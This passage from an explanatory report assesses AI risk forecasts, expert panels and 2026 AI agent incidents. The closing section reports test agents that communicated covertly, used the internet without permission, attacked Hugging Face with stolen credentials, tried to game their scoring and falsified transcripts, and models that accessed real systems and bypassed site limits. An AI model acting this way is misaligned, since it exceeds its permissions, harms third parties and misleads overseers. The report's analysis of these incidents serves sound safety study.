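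| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Part of the gap may come from things other than speed that experts associate with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation. Getting an overall figure also requires deciding how likely each scenario is. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70% would get 4.4% by 2100.

Another survey in 2026 gave much more alarming numbers. MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 types of risk, and the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years at 10% or more, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that, within the same period, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that could cost millions of lives.

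These figures don't directly contradict LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030. LEAP's catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity or about 800 million people, is hundreds of times larger than one that kills a few million. Gaining a dangerous capability is also different from using it. The choice of average may matter too, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports mean probabilities and LEAP reports medians. Readers who see "catastrophe" in both headlines could easily conclude that experts had changed their minds.

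Whether a forecast has come true also depends on how its terms are defined. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both systems.

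### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute later found that AI had improved faster than participants expected on three benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, exam questions and the reading of long texts.

A similar mistake affected estimates of biological risk. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels, such as matching a team of experts on a virology test. Over ten years, that would raise the chance from about 3% to 14%. Forecasters had expected AI to reach the virology level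 around 2030, but it did so in early 2025. The 1.5% estimate, which the experts thought applied to a distant future, in effect applied to the world they were already living in.

If faster progress raises risk, as LEAP's experts believe, forecasters who expect slow progress will underestimate risk too. The rapid-progress row of the table therefore deserves more attention. But this doesn't justify multiplying every estimate of catastrophe by a correction factor, because people can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about how much harm a given ability would do.

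Nobody has much of a track record on that second question. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The estimates differ by a factor of eight, and nobody will be able to score them for decades.

Forecasts of cybercrime are much easier to check. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert in LEAP's ninth wave predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the predictions were $46 billion and $70 billion. Reported losses depend on how many victims come forward, so even these forecasts cover only part of the harm.

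### Weekly forecasts from AI models

Expert surveys take weeks, and people get tired of answering questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) therefore uses a group of leading AI models to make new forecasts every week. Each model runs its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The questions cover catastrophes of all kinds, AI-related catastrophes, and biological and cyber risks. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or more slowly than expected.

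The main evidence for trusting these forecasts comes from ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. According to Epoch AI, the test asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training. The best models now come close to superforecasters on it. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of a survey about when AI would overtake superforecasters left out important nuance. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, though it favors combining people and AI.

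Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench would be weak evidence that AI can forecast catastrophe well. The institute waits 50 days before ranking a new model, because accuracy on very short-run questions doesn't always reflect forecasting ability. Accuracy over months may be just as poor a guide to accuracy over decades.

The models may also share errors, because they learn from much of the same text and their searches may lead them to the same articles. Suppose five models each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors were independent, averaging the forecasts would cut the typical error to about 4.5 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, averaging would cut it only to about 9.2 points. Close agreement among the five could then make the forecast look more certain than it is. If the models read LEAP's published forecasts, treating a match between AIRO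 and LEAP as confirmation would also count the same evidence twice.

Weekly updates are still useful for noticing when something has changed. But the forecast could rise from 4% to 5% because the institute added a new AI model to the group, even if the world was no more dangerous. Running the old and new groups side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the change came from adding the model.

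### The dispute over false precision

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Many specialists have a similar worry about much less extreme risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with the data available, since the added detail may give "a false sense of accuracy".

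In the $45 million example, if each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from about $3 million to $720 million. The errors probably wouldn't all point the same way, but even if they were independent, a typical error in the total would be a factor of four, giving a range of $11 million to $180 million. Adding more steps to the model would make it look more thorough, but each step would add another uncertain number and more possible correlations between numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45.

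Nobody can check the models against the disasters they describe, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with past floods. Jackson and colleagues also warn that estimates may cover only part of the danger, because any scenario the modelers leave out counts as zero risk. Using AI to simulate experts is also circular, since developers would be relying on AI to judge how dangerous AI is.

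Supporters of numerical estimates reply that leaving out numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. An official who calls a risk "significant" has still judged its size, but nobody else can tell what that judgment was. Murray and colleagues describe a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If consistent records later show no rise, the model is probably wrong, and its builders can look for the faulty estimate. A prediction that damage would rise "significantly" could be defended after almost any result. Regulators can also use numbers to set limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

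The two camps overlap, since Malcolm Murray, lead author on both SaferAI papers, also co-wrote the workshop paper. The camps mostly agree that the numbers are rough, but differ on what people will do with them. The defenders' argument is strongest for common cybercrime, where losses occur every year and estimates can be checked against them. Even there, checking will get harder, because attacks without AI are becoming rarer and researchers will lose their baseline. For epidemics and loss of control, a published number can expose disagreements between experts, but events may never show who was right.

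Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If one estimates yearly harm at $45 million and another at $400 million, a regulator shouldn't rely on either total. But if both show that protecting passwords would prevent more harm than training staff, the regulator can act on that finding. Modelers can also vary each input to see which ones change the result, and check individual steps even when they can't check the whole model. These methods make a model less fragile, but models can still agree because they share the same mistaken assumption.

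Rounding would also help. When the inputs are this uncertain, reporting "tens of millions of dollars" is more honest than reporting $45 million, as long as the modelers publish the inputs so that others can redo the calculation.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers already price coverage for attacks that have never occurred. After September 11, 2001, the US government created a program to share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with private insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying one part of that program for AI.

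Once a year, the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer calculates its losses from the policies it has sold, including property damage and disability claims. A contractor combines the answers and removes the names. All but small insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

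An AI scenario might describe a faulty update to a model that thousands of companies use, or a cyberattack run by AI agents. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his co-authors argue that writing such scenarios would be useful even without the prices, because it would make officials think about countermeasures. They also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears.

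That last claim is doubtful. The exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. A $200 billion loss has an expected cost of $2 billion a year if its yearly chance is 1%, but only $20 million if the chance is 0.01%. Insurers could estimate losses from an absurd scenario as carefully as from a realistic one. Estimates of likelihood would still have to come from risk models and forecasters. Insurers' figures would also leave out harm that no policy covers.

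Critics may also object that an AI catastrophe would be far harder to price than a bomb in one city because it could spread around the world and set off other catastrophes. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Carpenter and colleagues answer that much of the damage would resemble damage insurers already know how to value. For example, a hospital without computers loses about as much money whether a person or an AI agent shut them down. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

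The Treasury has used a new scenario for the terrorism program every year since at least 2020, so the totals can't show a trend. An AI version meant to track a risk that builds up slowly should use the same scenario each year. If insurers priced the same week-long failure of a major AI provider every year, and their estimate rose from $10 billion to $30 billion, officials would know that exposure had roughly tripled, even if no such failure had ever occurred.

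## How do expert panels write a shared assessment of the field?

Risk models, forecasts, test results and incident records reach governments separately and often conflict. Most governments lack the specialists to decide which to believe. Panels of experts therefore review the evidence on behalf of many countries and publish periodic assessments. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England.

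### From commission to publication

As host of the summit, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair the report. AISI and Mila, a Quebec research institute, provide the secretariat. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing one until they choose a long-term international home.

Governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. Some choose officials and others choose academics. On the July 2025 membership list, Canada's nominee is its chief science advisor and Brazil's is a professor at the University of São Paulo. The panel gives advice, but the Chair appoints the writers. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl.

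Outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society organizations, a group of senior researchers and the advisory panel then review a combined draft. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers comment on an assessment of their own products. Bengio and colleagues say that the writers consider all this feedback and use it where they see fit.

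The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition. The Chair makes the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can ask to have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The 2026 edition describes the roles slightly differently, giving the Chair, Bengio, ultimate responsibility for the report and the writing team joint and full discretion over its content.

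The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives governments much more power by having them approve the summary of each report line by line. Governments cannot block a sentence in the AI report, but they do not have to endorse the report either. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back the final version. With line-by-line approval, it could have held out for weaker wording. The Chair's final say probably made the report more accurate, but it did not help secure the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

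### How one chapter reaches its conclusion

The 2026 chapter on influence and manipulation shows how the writers combine separate studies into a judgment. They start with experiments that measure people's beliefs before and after reading AI-generated text or talking to a chatbot. Several of these experiments also measure how persuasive people are, for comparison.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in belief with AI | Change with human persuasion |
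|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 16.5 points | Not measured |

The propaganda study compared AI with real covert propaganda written by people, which may be why AI did slightly worse there. In the conspiracy study, the chatbot talked people out of their beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later. Bengio and colleagues conclude from these and similar studies that, in experiments, AI is often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise.

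The writers then ask whether this happens outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little evidence that people had widely shared the operations' content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. There are also reasons to expect smaller effects in ordinary life, where getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it and people hear competing views. The executive summary therefore describes real-world manipulation as "documented but not yet widespread" and adds that it may increase.

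The second half of that conclusion has much weaker support than the first. The 1% can't include AI-written text that nobody recognized, and the companies that investigated influence operations were examining misuse of their own products. Misuse could therefore be more widespread than has been detected.

In the chapter's assessment, the risk could increase sharply or level off. One study found that models trained with ten times as much computing power shifted beliefs by about 1.8 points more. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add only about 3.6 points. But developers can also train a model directly on whether it convinced people, and users may become more attached to chatbots.

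The chapter then lists what researchers don't know. They have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works and of whether AI is equally good at instilling true and false beliefs. They need more evidence on how long the effects last in realistic conditions and what part social media platforms play. Some of these gaps will be hard to fill, because a realistic experiment might require researchers to manipulate people without their knowledge. Every risk section has a list like this, so a reader of the next edition can check which gaps researchers have filled.

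### A narrower scope and faster updates

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops several subjects from the 2025 edition, including bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues argue that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the UN's new scientific panel could cover the broader subjects.

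This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it leaves a gap in the record, because comparing the two editions doesn't show whether privacy risks grew between January 2025 and February 2026. A focus on the frontier also favors risks that arrive with new models over those that grow with use. Environmental damage and the spread of personal data, for example, tend to build up gradually, without any leap in what models can do.

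The other major change was to publish between editions. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they issued a "Key Update" in October 2025. Since January, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25%. The longest 50% time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Three developers had released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

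The October update covered capabilities and what they meant for risk. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) focused on safeguards. It reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' defenses about half the time, and that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12.

The faster updates seem to have had less outside review. The November update thanks three people for feedback, while the 2026 edition lists 18 companies and about 30 civil society organizations as reviewers. The report still wasn't continuous, since the October update came more than eight months after the first edition, and neither update covered the whole field. But they were a clear improvement, because by autumn a policymaker who had read only the January edition would have had badly outdated figures.

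### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

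The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had earlier proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, to combine scientific rigor with political legitimacy. Under the UN's arrangement, the panel instead assesses the science, and governments discuss it at a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

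The panel published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on July 1, days before the first of these meetings. It has seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
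- governance and reliability

The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* web page. In the meantime, the panel can issue short briefs on particular subjects.

The UN panel's mandate is broader than that of the International AI Safety Report and includes benefits as well as risks. But the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI, so the panel does not cover autonomous weapons. The panel interprets this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military.

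The panel states its confidence for the report as a whole, describing the text as a "broad consensus" in which members don't have to endorse every point. A closing section lists seven areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs, the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks and whether governance measures work. In an entry especially relevant to accumulating risk, the panel finds that evidence on how individual use of AI affects society consists of snapshots and doesn't capture "the cumulative trajectory".

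Outside that list, readers can't easily tell firm findings from tentative ones. The panel states that false claims by AI proved as persuasive as true ones. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had listed almost the same question among the gaps in the evidence. New studies may have settled the question, or the two groups may have different standards of evidence. The panel also refers to documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes, but later acknowledges that experts disagree about recent examples.

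Summaries can lose important qualifications. In the body of the report, the panel writes that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The executive summary changes the year to 1945 and leaves out the United States, which makes a finding about one country appear to apply everywhere.

Press statements can go further still. In the United Nations (2026) announcement, Ressa says that the risks to societies, security and "our species" are too high. The report itself, which records what the 40 members agreed on, warns of possible catastrophic outcomes but makes no such overall judgment.

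### Every five years, or every October

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is much slower, returning to the same questions every five years. A standing committee of AI experts commissions each report from a new study panel. Michael Wooldridge, a British computer scientist, led the panel for the third report, which came out in November 2026. According to Stanford HAI, the institute that administers the study, the report answers 12 standing questions and examines two subjects in more depth.

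Repeating the questions makes change easier to see, and a long interval gives the panel time to find out which earlier expectations were wrong. Wooldridge's panel revisited the 2021 predictions and asked why experts had underestimated how far developers could get by making models larger. Stanford HAI (2026) describes the study as ranging from battlefield targeting to synthetic media, so it covers military uses that the UN panel must leave out.

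The drawback is that the answers go out of date between editions. ChatGPT appeared the year after the 2021 report, which remained the latest edition for another four years. A study published every five years can explain what happened, but it can't warn anyone about a danger that develops in six months. Stanford's yearly AI Index fills part of the gap with statistics. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) traces the index back to AI100.

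The State of AI Report comes out every year and doesn't seek consensus. Its author, Nathan Benaich, invests in AI companies. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is the ninth edition. It was published in October, and Benaich says that revisions continued until the last minute. He can be blunt in a way that committees rarely are. For example, he calls one Anthropic model a step back from an earlier one.

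Each edition includes predictions for the coming year, and a later one grades them. Benaich has correctly predicted, for example, that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm and that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1. The larger panels could usefully make and grade predictions too, because the results help readers judge how far to trust an author.

A few successes don't prove much, however. If a forecaster makes ten predictions that informed people already consider 80% likely, getting eight right shows no special insight. To judge a forecaster's skill, readers need the full list, including the failures, and preferably a probability for each prediction. Both of these examples concern business and technology, so they are little evidence of whether Benaich can foresee harm. Benaich also has money at stake. The introduction is optimistic about robotics and names four companies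 in Benaich's portfolio, which at least lets readers take this interest into account.

### The climate panel's fixed language

The IPCC defines the words its authors use for uncertainty. Likelihood terms correspond to ranges of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
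| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is a separate judgment about how well the evidence supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. For example, someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not.

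Fixed terms let readers follow a judgment over time. In 2001 the IPCC said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It said the human contribution was "very likely" the main cause in 2007 and "extremely likely", meaning at least 95%, in 2013. The exact claim varied a little, but readers could see that the scientists were becoming more certain and roughly by how much.

The AI reports have no equivalent. The UK government said that the IPCC's practices had helped inspire the principles for the International AI Safety Report. Under those principles, though, authors are only asked to say where experts agree and to explain where they don't. Bengio and colleagues use phrases such as "strong evidence" and "limited evidence" without defining them. They write that it is "plausible" that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.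 Like METR's "plausibly", the word is too vague to show whether the writers' view has changed since the previous edition.

They do borrow some numbers. The 2026 edition includes four scenarios from the OECD and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. In their article on the October update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which judged with 95–100% confidence that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027.

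Probabilities for rare AI disasters would be falsely precise. Confidence levels avoid that problem, and AI panels could adopt them now. In the manipulation chapter, a panel would probably assign high confidence to the finding about experiments, because many large studies agree. It might assign low or medium confidence to the finding that manipulation isn't yet widespread. Policymakers would then know which finding was more likely to change.

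### Are consensus reports worth the trouble?

The main argument for expert panels is that countries can't cooperate on a danger if they disagree about the basic facts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) makes this argument, citing climate change as a precedent in which a shared, science-based picture was an important first step toward collective action. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand" at the launch of the panel's report.

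A shared assessment matters most for countries that can't test AI themselves. The United Nations panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without a shared assessment, they would have to rely on the developers or on a more powerful government. It also gives negotiators a common baseline, so they can discuss what to do without first arguing about whose figures to use.

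A broad group of contributors makes such a report harder to dismiss. Senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to unfold. But the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

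Critics object that consensus favors cautious statements. In *Science* in 2007, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors warned that the IPCC's search for agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. That year, the IPCC's main projections of sea-level rise left out the possibility that ice flow would speed up, because scientists didn't understand it well enough to estimate it. Policymakers who looked only at the projected range could easily have missed one of the most serious dangers.

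An expert panel on AI could agree on wording that hides disagreement among its members. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of some disaster at 1% and the other two put it at 30%. All ten could accept the sentence "most experts consider this unlikely", but a government might prepare very differently if it knew about the two higher estimates. Footnotes for dissenting members help only if members use them, and they don't show how many people share the view.

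Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the Key Updates because a yearly report was too slow. Dependence on published work is harder to fix than delay. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, and its procedures give the writers no power to demand information that companies keep private. The UN panel acknowledges that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. More frequent reports would bring public evidence to governments sooner, but they would still lack the information that companies don't share.

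Agreement between panels isn't strong confirmation either, because they share people and sources. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN panel, which also repeatedly cites the report's 2026 edition. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work on risk models, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, helped write that edition. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but a government that counted each document as a separate source would count some of the same evidence and opinions twice.

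Caution is the easiest of these weaknesses to reduce. A panel could keep its agreed text and print the members' individual estimates beside the most important claims, without names if necessary. Governments would still get a common baseline and could also see when a minority of experts was much more worried than the rest.

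## Did the assessments see the agent incidents of 2026 coming?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then discovered that its own agents had entered outsiders' systems, and the UK's AISI had an incident in its own testing. Several expert groups had published warnings about AI agents in the preceding months, and those warnings can now be compared with the incidents.

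### What happened

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16 it announced that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack itself and found no tampering with public models or datasets, but did not know whose agents they were.

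On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents involved were its own. It had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 26, traces the trouble back to May.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
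| July 4–8 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the system, which wipes the messages, and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |

The alert therefore came 68 days after the first note and 11 days after the second message board. One OpenAI team had seen part of the problem after about two weeks, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

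Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. In its July statement, OpenAI credits its own security team. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face noticed the attack first in either case, and both accounts could be true, since OpenAI's timeline puts its alert three days after that announcement.

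The known harm was limited. Besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents used four accounts on four other services and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, CFO Dive reported. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic announced on July 30 that it had searched more than 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had accessed a real organization's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. They treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. Two of the three organizations hadn't noticed. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm.

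Anthropic had announced a fourth case by September 10, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). In October it disclosed that Claude had also submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

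*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two more incidents. In AISI's test, agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. In May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and some posed as its administrator. The public learned of this only in early September, though Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months.

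### The August investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack. They spent a total of six days at the company, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

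Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, while METR's president later told the US Senate that there were about 10,000. The 700 attackers were 7% of the total if there were 10,000 agents, or about 2% if there were 30,000. But they were 58% of the agents that used the board, and during the attack more than 90% of the agents active there soon joined in. The agents also achieved things together that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have managed alone. A test that runs each agent in isolation would miss both how readily agents join in and what they can achieve together.

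The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the scoring worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were also mistaken about how the scoring worked, so the attack did not improve their scores.

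Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked, though only on a small scale. They apparently did so to fool the automatic scorer, but the falsified parts could also mislead a human investigator who relies on the transcripts.

The investigators looked mainly at July 7 to 13. The events of May and OpenAI's response to them were outside their scope, so they did not examine why the early signs led to so little action. That is arguably the most useful question for preventing a repeat.

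### How the earlier warnings compare

A warning can describe the right kind of event but not its likelihood or timing, and people may not act even on a warning that gets all three right. The table compares four assessments on these points.

| Assessment | Kind of event | Likelihood | Timing | Action before July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | Related abilities | Not given | Past trends only | None publicly known |
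| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Partly | Experts disagreed | Not given | None publicly known |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Mostly | "Plausibly" | Growing within months | None publicly known |
| UN panel's preliminary report, July 1, 2026 | Only in general terms | No overall judgment | Not given | Too late |

The July agents used stolen credentials and software flaws to run commands on another company's servers. They didn't need to copy themselves onto other computers, so AISI's self-replication tests, on which it had reported rapid progress, were less relevant than its hacking tests. The hacking results showed the necessary skills improving quickly, but they couldn't show whether agents would use those skills against a real company without being told to. AISI had warned readers not to treat its trends as a forecast, so it would be unfair to fault it for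 not predicting when the incidents would happen.

The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving. The July attack doesn't contradict that judgment, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both stopped the agents. The report also noted that models were finding loopholes in their tests more often, and an attempt to cheat on a test led to the attack. Still, a reader who remembered only that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control might have felt reassured about lesser failures that the definition leaves out.

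METR came closest to anticipating the incidents, concluding that small rogue deployments were already plausible inside AI companies. secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, stressed that this had not been true six months earlier. METR had also found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, which describes the July incidents well.

The agents only partly fit METR's definition of a "rogue deployment", which meant agents running without human knowledge or permission, because OpenAI had launched them deliberately and then lost track of what they were doing. METR also judged that a large rogue deployment couldn't stay hidden from an active investigation. The July attack is consistent with this, since OpenAI found the link between its agents and Hugging Face within a day of starting to investigate. But METR's judgment assumed that someone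 was investigating, and hundreds of agents had worked together for more than a week before anyone at OpenAI was looking for them.

METR deserves partial credit for its timing. It expected the risk to change substantially within months, and the attack came about two months later. But the change METR expected was that rogue deployments would become harder to detect and stop, and the attack doesn't show that they had, since Hugging Face caught it within a week.

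The UN panel warned of possible catastrophic outcomes, but this warning was too general to count as a prediction of July's events. By the time the panel published, OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for seven weeks. The panel had little chance of knowing this because it depends largely on what developers choose to share.

None of the four is publicly known to have changed how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI had taken part in METR's assessment, yet it ran the July evaluation with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. AISI had spent years testing agents for dangerous abilities and still had an incident. Publishing warnings evidently wasn't enough to prevent incidents, even at organizations that helped produce them.

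### Warnings that did not come true

Passages that now look prophetic are easy to find in old reports, so a fair comparison must also include warnings that haven't come true.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared misuse. When it released the model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Three developers added safeguards in 2025 because they feared AI-assisted biological weapons, but no attack with such a weapon is publicly known. METR analyzed the threat of agents that could copy themselves, earn money from scams and acquire their own computing power. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* notes that METR then gave its specific threshold for this threat a lower priority. Nobody has reported a self-sustaining population of such agents.

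These aren't all mistakes. Safeguards may have prevented some of the harm, and rare events don't happen in most years. If a disaster has a 1.5% chance of happening each year, forecasters should expect 98.5% of years to pass without one. The warning about GPT-2 looks more like a false alarm, because other people could soon use the full model and little harm followed.

An organization that issues enough warnings will probably get one right even if it has no special insight. If it warns of 20 unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance of occurring in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will occur that year.

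A loosely worded forecast is even easier to count as correct. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. The attack then looked like the work of a criminal or a hostile state using AI agents. Five days later it turned out to be an accident in a developer's own test, which needs different remedies. Anyone who had predicted "a cyberattack by AI agents" could claim to have been right under either explanation.

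Other forecasts were about much more harmful events than July's attack on Hugging Face. A month before the attack, LEAP's experts had been asked about events causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The attack fell far short of both thresholds, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the experts were right.

### Incidents found months late

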